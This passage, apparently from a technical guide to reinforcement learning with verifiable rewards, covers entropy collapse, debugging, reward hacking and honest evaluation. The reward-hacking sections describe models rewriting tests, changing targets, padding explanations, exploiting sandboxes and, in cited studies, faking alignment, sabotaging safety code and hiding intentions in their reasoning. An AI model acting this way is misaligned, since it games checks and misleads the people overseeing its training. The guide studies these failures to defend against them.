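Other researchers explain the collapse somewhat differently. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists clipping, the reuse of old answers, and early overconfidence at a few decision points among the proposed causes. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) finds that the tokens that lower entropy consistently outweigh those that raise it, and its method rescales the two kinds of update to balance them. Hao and colleagues' method, STEER, estimates how much each token will change the entropy and weights it accordingly. Both methods reportedly improved results on six mathematics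 benchmarks, and STEER also did so on three programming benchmarks. These results come from the methods' own designers, so they don't show which remedy a small run should use.

Low entropy isn't always a problem. According to *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), average entropy combines correct answers with wrong ones and reasoning with formatting, and it didn't consistently track performance in the paper's experiments on Qwen2.5-3B. A decline can mean that the policy has stopped making certain errors or has lost a valid way to solve a problem. The paper uses "harmful collapse" only for a loss of distinct correct solutions that comes with lower coverage over many attempts or worse results on unfamiliar problems. A quick check is to sample 16 answers per problem on a held-out set at an early and a late checkpoint. If the later checkpoint gets a higher share of answers right but solves fewer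 problems at least once, the loss of variety is harmful.

On a small budget, the simplest remedies are a lower learning rate, a sampling temperature of 1 and an earlier checkpoint. DAPO's higher clipping bound can help only if each batch gets several updates. An entropy bonus, which adds a multiple of $H$ to the objective, is easy to implement but raises uncertainty at all tokens, including those that should be certain, such as the digits of a finished calculation.

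### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| reward stuck at zero | the verifier can't find the answers, the prompt is wrong, or the problems are too hard | read 20 answers; submit the answer key to the verifier | fix the parsing or the prompt; use easier problems or a short round of SFT |
| format reward rises, correctness stays flat | most groups contain no correct answer, so only format separates the scores | count the groups with at least one correct answer | use easier problems; give format credit only to correct answers |
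| length grows to the limit | the loss favors long wrong answers, the model repeats itself, or it never produces its end token | compare the lengths of correct and wrong answers; read the last lines of truncated ones | average over all tokens or divide by a constant; fix the end token; raise the limit if it cuts off good work |
| sudden collapse | the learning rate is too high, a KL term dominates, or the generation engine has the wrong weights | look at entropy, gradient size and groups with equal scores just before the collapse | return to an earlier checkpoint; lower the learning rate; remove the KL term |
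| training reward rises, held-out accuracy falls | reward hacking, memorized problems, or different prompts and limits in the test | read the highest-scoring answers; use the same prompt and verifier for both | repair the verifier; add problems; stop earlier |

Training longer rarely helps when the reward is exactly zero. Unsloth advises waiting at least 300 steps for the reward to increase, and says it can take 1,000 or more. Each step in its guide covers one problem, so 300 steps correspond to about 38 updates of eight problems each. With eight answers per problem, that is 2,400 attempts. If none is correct, the average pass rate is almost certainly below 0.2%, which is too low to expect much from more training. Waiting makes more sense when the reward is low and noisy but not zero.

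Entropy helps distinguish two kinds of collapse. If it falls towards zero and the answers in a group look alike, the policy has become too deterministic. If it rises sharply and the answers turn into random tokens, as in Raschka's KL run, the updates have damaged the model, and further training from that checkpoint is unlikely to repair it.

Longer answers aren't a problem in themselves. Raschka expects length to increase early in training, ideally along with accuracy, but JustRL's answers became much shorter while accuracy rose. A change in length needs investigating when held-out accuracy doesn't improve with it.

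### The order in which to debug

It helps to run the whole pipeline on a toy task before looking for the fault in a long mathematics run. Reversing a word works well. For example, the prompt gives "stone" and the correct answer is "enots". A line of Python generates the answer key, the verifier only compares two strings, and the answers take a few tokens. Word length sets the difficulty, so it is easy to find problems the model solves 20 to 80% of the time. If correctness doesn't rise clearly on this task, the fault is probably in the code or the settings.

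Two controls make the toy test stricter. If every answer gets the same reward, the weights shouldn't change, provided there is no KL penalty, entropy bonus or weight decay. If correct answers earn 0 and wrong ones 1, accuracy should fall. A pipeline that passes these tests can still fail on the real task, because the toy test's short words don't test the mathematics verifier or the token limit.

On the real task, the **verifier** is the first thing to check, because wrong scores make all later results unreliable and the check needs no GPU. cmpatino tested the reward function against the benchmark's actual scorer before training.

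The next thing to check is the **prompt template**. The code should print one complete prompt exactly as the model receives it, including the special tokens that mark where the answer begins. A base model may need worked examples, as Hou's did. The average correctness at step 0 should match the pass rate measured before training, apart from noise. If it is much lower, training and the earlier measurement probably use different prompts or token limits.

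**Sampling** comes third. At a temperature of 0, all the answers in a group are the same, so the model can't learn anything from them. Many truncated answers mean that the length limit is too low or the model fails to end its answers. If vLLM generates the answers, the trainer should assign their tokens almost the same probabilities as vLLM did. A gap that grows with every update suggests that vLLM is still using old weights.

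The optimizer settings are worth changing only after that. The learning rate is the best place to start, since tripling it made a stable run fail in Hou's experiments. Each test should start from the same checkpoint and change one setting. A setting that seems to fix the problem should be rerun with a second seed, because the same configuration can be stable in one run and collapse in the next.

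## When the model learns to satisfy the verifier instead of the task

Held-out accuracy can rise along with the training reward and still be misleading if the same flawed verifier scores both. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) counts a rollout as reward hacking when it earns the training reward but fails a full check of the task. An accidental error that the verifier misses also fits this definition. These answers become a training problem when the policy produces them more and more often because they earn reward.

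Over-optimizing a reward differs from overfitting. As the RLHF Book explains, an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized model gets better at what the reward measures, even on new problems, but the reward doesn't accurately measure the intended task.

### Why a program is harder to fool than a reward model

In *Lecture 9*, Lambert describes an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized policies against the smaller models. The policies' scores from the smaller models kept rising, while their scores from the large model peaked and then fell.

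A learned reward model gives almost every answer a slightly different score, so some answers score higher than others even when all of them are bad. The policy can therefore learn to exploit a flaw in the scoring gradually. If the correct answer is 408, an exact-match check gives zero to both 409 and gibberish, so the policy can learn an exploit only after sampling one that works completely.

That protection is limited because a run samples many answers. Over 300 steps of 64 rollouts, an exploit with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each rollout turns up about 19 times. On a problem the policy can't otherwise solve, the rollout that uses it will be the only one in its group that earns a reward.

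A program also checks only the result, not how the model reached it. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, often listed the direction of each train instead. The list fits every example, so the verifier accepts it. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which were not trained with RLVR, didn't do this. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison only suggests that RLVR is the cause. Applying the submitted rule to trains with new names would catch this, because only a real rule would still work.

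### Loose answer matching

The first function below accepts any response that contains the correct answer somewhere.

```python
def loose(response, key):
    return float(key in response)

def repaired(response, key):
    boxes = find_boxes(response)
    return float(bool(boxes) and same_value(boxes[-1], key))
```

If every answer is a whole number below 1,000, a response that counts from 0 to 999 always earns the reward. The repaired verifier checks only the last box, which must contain a single value.

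*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) measured what this kind of flaw does in training. The task uses programs that allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The model must explain which features led to the decision. Because the programs are small enough to check every case, the team could compute the right explanation exactly and compare it with what each flawed reward reinforced. The true score combines precision (how many of the cited features matter) and recall (how many of the features that matter are cited).

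They trained a 4B model for 150 steps per run, on a single laptop.

| Reward used in training | Runs | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| no training | – | 0.731 |
| exact score | 2 | 0.871 |
| language model reads the explanation | 1 | 0.865 |
| correct decision only | 1 | 0.714 |
| recall only | 1 | 0.692 |
| cited features are enough to fix the decision | 2 | 0.653 |

The last two rewards have no term for precision, so citing an extra feature never lowers them. The policy learned to pad its explanations. In one late example it cited eight features where three decided the outcome, which gives full recall but a precision of only 3/8. In the first run with the last reward, that reward ended at 0.940, while the true score had fallen to 0.667. Rewarding only the decision caused a different failure. Every rollout soon got the decision right, so 137 of the 150 steps had no differences in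 reward to learn from.

The direction of the effect is better established than its size. On the laptop, the last reward lowered the true score by 0.218 compared with exact training. In ten runs with a second implementation, it lowered the score by only 0.017 to 0.096, and the drop was more than two standard errors in seven of those runs.

### Weak or visible tests

Suppose the task is to write a function that squares a number, and the prompt shows both tests.

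```python
def visible_only(program):
    return float(program(2) == 4 and program(3) == 9)

def repaired(program, hidden_inputs):
    outputs = run_in_sandbox(program, hidden_inputs)
    return float(outputs == [n * n for n in hidden_inputs])
```

A program that only looks up the answers for 2 and 3 in a table passes the first check, but the second check uses inputs that aren't in the prompt. All rollouts in a group should get the same hidden inputs, or equally good programs could get different rewards by chance.

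A model can also exploit the sandbox. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, mentions test environments with planted exploits, including objects that compare as equal to anything and programs that exit before the tests finish. The sandbox should therefore return plain numbers, and the comparison should happen outside the process that runs the model's code. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) also mentions checkers that accept printed output as proof of success, which a program can satisfy by printing "all tests passed" without passing any.

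### Graders swayed by wording and bonuses that outweigh correctness

A language model that grades whole solutions can respond to their tone. The fix is to show it less.

```python
def swayed(response, key):
    return grader(f"Key: {key}. Is this solution right? {response}")

def repaired(response, key):
    answer = last_box(response)
    if not has_letter_or_digit(answer) or len(answer) > 50:
        return 0.0
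    return grader(f"Key: {key}. Answer: {answer}. Equivalent?")
```

The repaired version blocks the single braces that fooled Huang and colleagues' grader, and it keeps a confident opening sentence from reaching the grader. It suits only short answers. Not every grader gets hacked. The language model that Arunkumar and colleagues used as a grader did no measurable harm, though they trained against it only once.

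Extra reward terms are the easiest flaw to find on paper.

```python
def wordy(correct, words):
    return correct + 0.002 * words

def repaired(correct, words):
    return correct * (1 - 0.2 * min(words / 1000, 1))
```

Under the first rule, a wrong answer of 600 words earns 1.2 and a correct one of 50 words earns 1.1. Under the second, a wrong answer always earns zero and a correct one at least 0.8. Lowering the weight in the first rule wouldn't be enough, because GRPO normalizes the rewards.

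Instructions with checkable constraints need a separate check on the content. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), earlier projects used a preference model or a language model for this. Both take extra memory and time during training.

### How a few bad examples seed hacking

Khalifa and colleagues built Countdown-Code to study where reward hacking comes from. The model receives two Python files, one containing a Countdown puzzle with an empty slot for the solution and the other containing the test. The model can fill in a correct expression, but it can also change the target number or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The training reward depends on the test file the model returns, plus a small format reward. A separate check against the original puzzle, which the training code never uses, shows whether the model solved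 it.

Of eight models trained with GRPO alone, only two learned to cheat, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The others got better at the puzzle.

The team then fine-tuned the models on solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They kept every solution that passed its test, a common way to filter such data. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle, and those solutions passed too. About 190 of the 15,599 examples (1.2%) were cheats. Hacking was still close to zero after fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, however, several models that hadn't exploited the test before learned to do so, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. The result depends on the model, since Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to cheat.

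Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also learned a particular method of cheating from the examples. It almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without examples, always changed the target to a number it could reach.

In a follow-up, the team varied the share of cheating solutions in sets of 2,000 examples. The three small models started hacking earlier with 10 or 20% than with 5%. Since the number of examples never changed, the cause must be the share of cheating solutions. Someone who distills before running RLVR needs to check the teacher's answers against the original tests and the original problem, not just confirm that they pass the tests.

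The habit carried over to other programming tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested the trained models on HumanEval, showing them up to three tests per problem and hiding the rest. A language model flagged solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed values. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the flagged share rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The flags agreed moderately to substantially with human judgements. Because the share counts only programs that pass, part of the rise could come from the models producing fewer genuine solutions.

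### Why some loopholes spread and others don't

Zhang found no such growth in an experiment closer to ordinary practice. He trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems with five random seeds and 400 steps per run. One set of runs used MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about a hundred automatically generated ones. He preregistered the main comparisons.

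The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points. On held-out problems, models trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher than models trained with the weak ones (95% upper bound 0.75). The stronger tests were also used to score the held-out problems, which should have favored the models trained with them, so the small gap is good evidence that the weak tests did little damage at this scale.

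Zhang also checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that the stronger tests would have rejected, and confirmed that about half were wrong. The share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed the same from the first training steps, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. They looked like real attempts to solve the task, and the 55 wrong programs in the largest category were all different.

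A short calculation shows how a policy can keep the errors it started with. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Two answers with the same reward get the same multiplier, so their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and, 10% of the time, gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. As $\beta$ approaches zero, these rates approach 75% and 25%. The verifier's pass rate rises from 40% to 100%, while true accuracy rises from 30% to 75%, and one in four accepted answers is still wrong.

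Real training doesn't reach this optimum, because all problems share the same weights. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied the consequences with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. It learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

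When the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the share ended at 16% on average. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes the model more likely to give it on other problems too, while rejecting it has the opposite effect. Training on the other problems therefore discourages a wrong answer that is accepted on only one.

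The 16% is an average over ten seeds, whose results ranged from 2% to 56%, and the median was below the starting level. But at three times the learning rate, the share rose for every seed, by 60 points on average.

This may explain why the other two experiments disagree. Rewriting the test works on every puzzle in Countdown-Code, while most of Zhang's wrong programs passed only because one problem's tests had a gap. Li and colleagues offer their account as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet tested it on these larger models.

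### Effects beyond the training task

Khalifa and colleagues also summarize a November 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks then misbehaved in unrelated situations. They pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code meant for safety research. The team could reduce this spread by preventing the hacking, by making the later safety training more varied, or by telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The last method, inoculation prompting, is meant to stop the model from associating the exploit with bad behavior in general.

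Those were large models in realistic coding environments. No comparable evidence exists for a 1.5B model trained on arithmetic. Countdown-Code shows only that cheating on one programming task can lead to cheating on others.

### How robust mathematics and code really are

Lambert writes in the RLHF Book that RLVR usually needs no reward model because "the models are robust to over-optimization in these domains", meaning mathematics and code. He qualifies this in his lecture, noting that models trained with reinforcement learning at scale now exploit graders, test harnesses and tools.

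The claim holds up well for mathematics with a single numerical answer and an exact comparison. A policy can still guess or reason badly, but it can't earn the reward reliably without getting the number right. For code, Zhang's results support the claim for short functions when the model can't access the tests. Countdown-Code contradicts the claim when the model can edit the tests, even though the underlying task is plain arithmetic. The subject matters less than how much of the task the verifier checks and whether the model can alter the verifier.

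### Defences and the evidence for them

**Fixing the environment should come first.** In Countdown-Code, the training code could take only the expression from the model's file and evaluate it with its own copy of the numbers, the target and the test. Both exploits would then earn no reward, and no penalty would be needed. More generally, the model's code should have no write access to anything that determines its score.

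Hidden tests close the most common gap in programming tasks. Zhang's stronger tests removed the inflated reward but added little real ability. When time is short, the first errors to fix are those the model already makes on many problems. In experiments by Li and colleagues, two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 points.

**Sampling before training can reveal loopholes.** Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. This count predicted well which problems would reward wrong programs during training (rank correlation 0.80), but not how much harm they would do.

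For rewards with partial credit, Arunkumar and colleagues suggest writing pairs of answers whose true quality is known and counting how often the reward function scores the worse one higher, with a tie counting as half. By this measure, rewarding only the decision had an error rate of 50%, no better than chance, while the reward for citing enough features had an error rate of 21%. They also recommend checking whether a reward overrates or underrates answers, since overrating did more damage.

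**A second verifier should stay out of the reward.** It can be a larger set of tests or a different grader, and it should score only saved checkpoints. If its score becomes part of the reward, the policy can learn to satisfy it too. In the padding experiment, the training reward looked excellent, and only the separate exact score showed the decline.

**Reading high-reward rollouts.** According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), even a complete record of a training run doesn't help detect wrongly accepted answers. Someone has to judge at least some responses independently. If 5% of accepted rollouts are hacks, a random sample of 60 will contain at least one about 95% of the time. Problems that went from never solved to always solved within a few steps are worth checking separately.

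Planting loopholes can automate part of detecting reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) builds on environments with known weaknesses, such as a hidden file that contains the solution. If the model opens the file, the environment records a hack. This method detects only hacks that use the planted loopholes.

One defence is to **stop training early** if the second verifier's score falls while the reward keeps rising. This works when the policy learns the task before it discovers the exploit, as happened when Huang and colleagues' policy fooled the grader after 450 steps. It wouldn't have helped in Zhang's runs, where the errors were present from the start. None of these studies compares stopping rules, so the case for stopping early rests on the shape of the curves. A KL penalty also slows the drift, but even at its optimum it leaves the starting model's share of hacks unchanged.

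**Penalties should come last.** Khalifa and colleagues compared several defences on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after it had learned from the contaminated examples. In one case, they removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning.

| Defence | Puzzles hacked | Puzzles truly solved |
|---|---|---|
| remove cheating examples before SFT | near zero | about 78% |
| lower the reward for detected hacks | under 20% | recovers and keeps rising |
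| tell the model not to edit the tests | under 20% | about 40% |
| stricter version of the same instruction | under 20% | falls to zero |
| inoculation prompting | under 20% | drops, then partly recovers |

Clean data worked best and has to be prepared only once. The penalty was second best, and the largest penalty also cut the hacking rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%.

The penalty still left a hack with a reward of at least 0.25, compared with zero for an honest failure. In a group containing only hacks and honest failures, GRPO's normalization gives the hacks the same advantage as a full reward would. A detected hack should therefore earn no more than an honest failure. In Countdown-Code, this takes no extra work, because comparing the files with the originals catches every hack.

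*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same puzzles but adds a learned reward for answers that resemble demonstrations. The trained model hacked very little and solved nearly as many puzzles as one trained on the true reward, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained hacks. The paper warns that the method won't always prevent hacking.

The penalty should apply to what the model did, not to its written reasoning. Khalifa and colleagues describe work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in which a model under stronger optimization pressure learned to hide its intentions in its reasoning while it kept hacking. Anyone reading the rollouts would then lose one of the best ways to notice the hacking.

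## Measuring whether reasoning improved

A higher test score may reflect little improvement in reasoning, even when the policy hasn't exploited the verifier. The most common mistake is to treat gains from learning the answer format as gains in mathematical ability. The gap between the strict and lenient GSM8K gains in *GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B* shows how large this error can be.

| Scoring | Before | After | Gain |
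|---|---|---|---|
| strict: only a number inside the answer tags counts | 1.7% | 48.7% | 47.0 |
| lenient: without tags, the last number in the response counts | 38.3% | 55.0% | 16.7 |

The untrained model could solve many of the problems but rarely used the tags. On one question, it correctly worked out that a runner covers 540 meters a week but got no credit under strict scoring because it wrote the answer in a plain sentence instead of inside the tags.

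Even the gain under lenient scoring may overstate the improvement. Steringa measured 65.3% for the base version of the same model when the prompt contained only the question, higher than the 55.0% measured here after training. His result has a margin of error of about 12 points either way because he used only 60 problems, but the gap suggests that the prompt asking for tags lowered the untrained model's score. Part of the gain may therefore come from training recovering some of that loss.

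### A fair baseline

The right baseline is the untrained model with the best prompt anyone can find. Jayadas and colleagues searched for that prompt before training. Replacing a long default prompt with a minimal one multiplied the untrained model's share of exact matches by 6.6, and picking the best of 12 variants multiplied it by about 1.7 again. Together, these prompt changes raised the share about elevenfold, and their best training run raised it a further 3.8-fold. If they had used the untrained model with the default prompt as the baseline, the trained model would have looked roughly 40 times as good.

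Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the models' scores before training in seven widely read reinforcement learning papers against official figures and standardized tests. In most of the papers these scores were much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly. Some official figures came from prompts with worked examples, which the trained models didn't get. Chandak and colleagues concede that this isn't entirely fair, but argue that training should at least beat a change of prompt, which requires no training. Testing each model with its own best prompt avoids the problem.

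The best prompt depends on the kind of model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowered the accuracy of its base models. Instruction-tuned models usually do worse without their template, so a baseline test should try prompts with and without the template.

Both models also need the same token limit and the same lenient parser. The limit should be generous, because the trained model has learned to finish within the training limit and the untrained one hasn't. Testing at the training limit would therefore favor the trained model even if its mathematics hadn't improved.

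### How large a difference has to be

If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ test problems, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For a score of 47%, that gives:

| Test problems | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 30 (one year of AIME) | ±17.9 points |
| 200 | ±6.9 points |
| 500 (MATH-500) | ±4.4 points |
| 1,319 (GSM8K) | ±2.7 points |

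Testing both models on the same problems gives a more precise comparison, because only the problems on which they differ add noise. Suppose that, out of 500 problems, the trained model solves 45 that the untrained one missed and misses 25 that the untrained one solved. The gain is 20 problems, or 4 points, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{45+25}/500$, or 1.7 points. The 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 7.3 points. If each model were tested on a separate set of 500 problems, the interval would extend about 6 points either side of the gain and would include zero.

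In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each to measure how much scores vary when only the random seed for sampling changes. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15 must be the distance between the best and worst runs, since a test of 30 independent problems can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. In their main results, DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model has a standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME 2024.

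Changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on different GPU clusters moved them by up to 8. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests. Averaging reduces the sampling noise, but a test with 30 problems is still a small sample of the problems a model might face.

In a retest of published models under the same conditions, the three Open-RS models averaged within a point of the distilled model they started from across six tests, while DeepScaleR gained 4.6 points. Training from base models had clearer effects. Oat-Zero, which the developers of Dr. GRPO trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 79.4% on MATH-500, up from the base model's 64.3%, although Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%.

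Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that SFT on a stronger model's reasoning gives larger and more general gains than reinforcement learning. This agrees with the evidence for distillation. However, they compared finished models that differed in data and compute, and JustRL later got much larger gains from the same distilled model. Their conclusion therefore applies more to the reinforcement learning recipes of early 2025 than to reinforcement learning in general.

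Training again with a different seed shows how much the result depends on the training run, which repeating the test doesn't. If three runs gain 3, 6 and 9 points, the average gain is 6, but the 95% interval is 7.5 points either way because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Three seeds can confirm a large, consistent gain but can't rank two methods that perform similarly.

Choosing the checkpoint that scores best on the test problems, as in *Tina*, can greatly inflate the reported score. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each is tested once on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points in the scores. On average, the highest score will be about 7 points above the checkpoints' true level. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate validation set removes this bias, as does deciding in advance to use the last one.

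### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed that a large gain needn't come from the verifier. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and varied only the condition for earning a reward of 1. The last column below compares the MATH-500 scores with the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the model before this training.

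| An answer earns 1 if | Gain over the reported start (49.4%) | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| it matches a common *wrong* answer | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| it contains a non-empty box | 13.8 | −1.1 |

The trained models might also have scored higher under the other team's settings, so the last column isn't a corrected result, but it shows that the choice of baseline accounts for up to 15 points. A prompt can have the same effect. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", it scored 64.4%.

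That sentence works because the model already had a habit of writing Python code. It did so in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and was right in 60.9% of those answers but only 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the two accuracies stayed the same, that increase would add about 10 points to overall accuracy, roughly half the gain from random rewards. Less repetition in the answers may explain some of the rest.

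Random rewards can reinforce a model's existing habits, even though each answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which limits downward pushes on a very likely token but never upward ones. If a token starts at 85% probability, for example, clipping stops the downward push once the probability falls below 68%. The net effect favors tokens that were already likely. Runs with one update per batch, which avoids clipping, improved or got worse by chance.

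Random rewards mostly failed on other model families. OLMo2 gained substantially only from correct rewards, and Llama models gained little or lost accuracy with random or wrong ones. Qwen also ended 5 points lower with wrong rewards than with correct ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the average reward during training was 149% higher with completely wrong answer keys than with clean ones because the model could easily match its own errors, but its final accuracy was lower. A rising training reward is therefore not evidence of better reasoning.

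### Memorized test problems

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often a model reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

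Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. This is strong evidence that it had seen many of the older problems, often with solutions.

To test whether memorization explains the gains from random rewards, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, such as nested fractions with squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards gave small and unstable gains at best, and inverted rewards quickly ruined it.

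Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the earlier gains. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because the new problems are long calculations, and a habit that helps with competition problems may not help with those. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which it couldn't have done by repeating memorized answers. But it stopped using code when they rewrote the same problem as a different story, so it may have memorized methods tied to particular wordings.

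Later work hasn't settled the cause of these gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy and doesn't supply a useful signal. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it treats questions the model answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards as leaked, and the model could have learned to solve some of them.

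In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues emphasize the clipping bias and warn that large gains on Qwen may not reflect real improvements in capability. Gupta and Joshi reviewed the dispute later that year and call the question open, but they find agreement that a test that predates the model can make any reward look useful.

### Three controls

A **random-reward run** uses the same prompts, settings and number of steps as the main run but replaces the verifier with a coin flip. If the main run gains 12 points and the random-reward run gains 8, only about 4 points depend on the verifier. When the main concern is formatting, a run that rewards only format is a useful alternative. Either control needs more than one seed if its result is close to the main run's.

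**Testing on a second model family** shows whether a method works beyond Qwen. OLMo is a good choice because its training data is public, so anyone can search it for the test problems. Someone who only wants one better Qwen model can skip this control, but then shouldn't claim the method works in general.

**Problems written after the model's release** protect against memorization. Gains on older and newer problems can differ greatly. LIMR, another model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 10 points over its base on AIME 2024 but lost about one on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such gaps as overfitting by reinforcement learning, but the completion test suggests that memorized problems contributed too. AIME 2025 is already too old for many current models. New competitions contain few problems, so a program that generates fresh ones is often the only practical way to get several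 hundred.

Contamination can also hide progress. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a model with an inflated starting score has less room to show a gain.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

A real gain may mean that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these cases using pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. For a problem with pass rate $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$.

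Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one 20% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After training, the model solves the easier problem 90% of the time and never solves the harder one.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 32 | 74% | 50% |
| 256 | over 99% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as accurate with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at nine attempts. Yue and colleagues found this crossover in Qwen2.5 and Llama models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. On Minerva, the 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In the researchers' training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

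One study concludes that RLVR makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely and adds no new ones. By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 7B model beat its base model at every number of attempts. Common changes to RLVR training didn't alter the overall result. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 helped slightly, and adding a small KL penalty made pass@128 much worse.

Lucky guesses can inflate this measurement. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would hit the right one at least once in 256 attempts on 23% of problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems and found that the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on AIME 2024. Programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck, showed the same crossover. The claim that the base model could already have written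 the trained model's solutions has less support, because the probability comparison behind it used only two problems.

NVIDIA's ProRL project replied in 2025 that training for much longer and on more varied tasks can produce solutions that the starting model doesn't find. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim about training on problems in a deliberate order.

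*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems instead of the average. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving others that the base model had solved. The average can therefore fall even when the model solves new problems.

Such a comparison needs a second set of 256 attempts from the base model. If the base model's pass rate on a problem is 0.2%, it fails all 256 attempts 60% of the time, and it would solve the problem in a second set 40% of the time without any training. The paper's other experiment avoids this selection effect. When only the problems with no correct answer in eight attempts contributed to the updates, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

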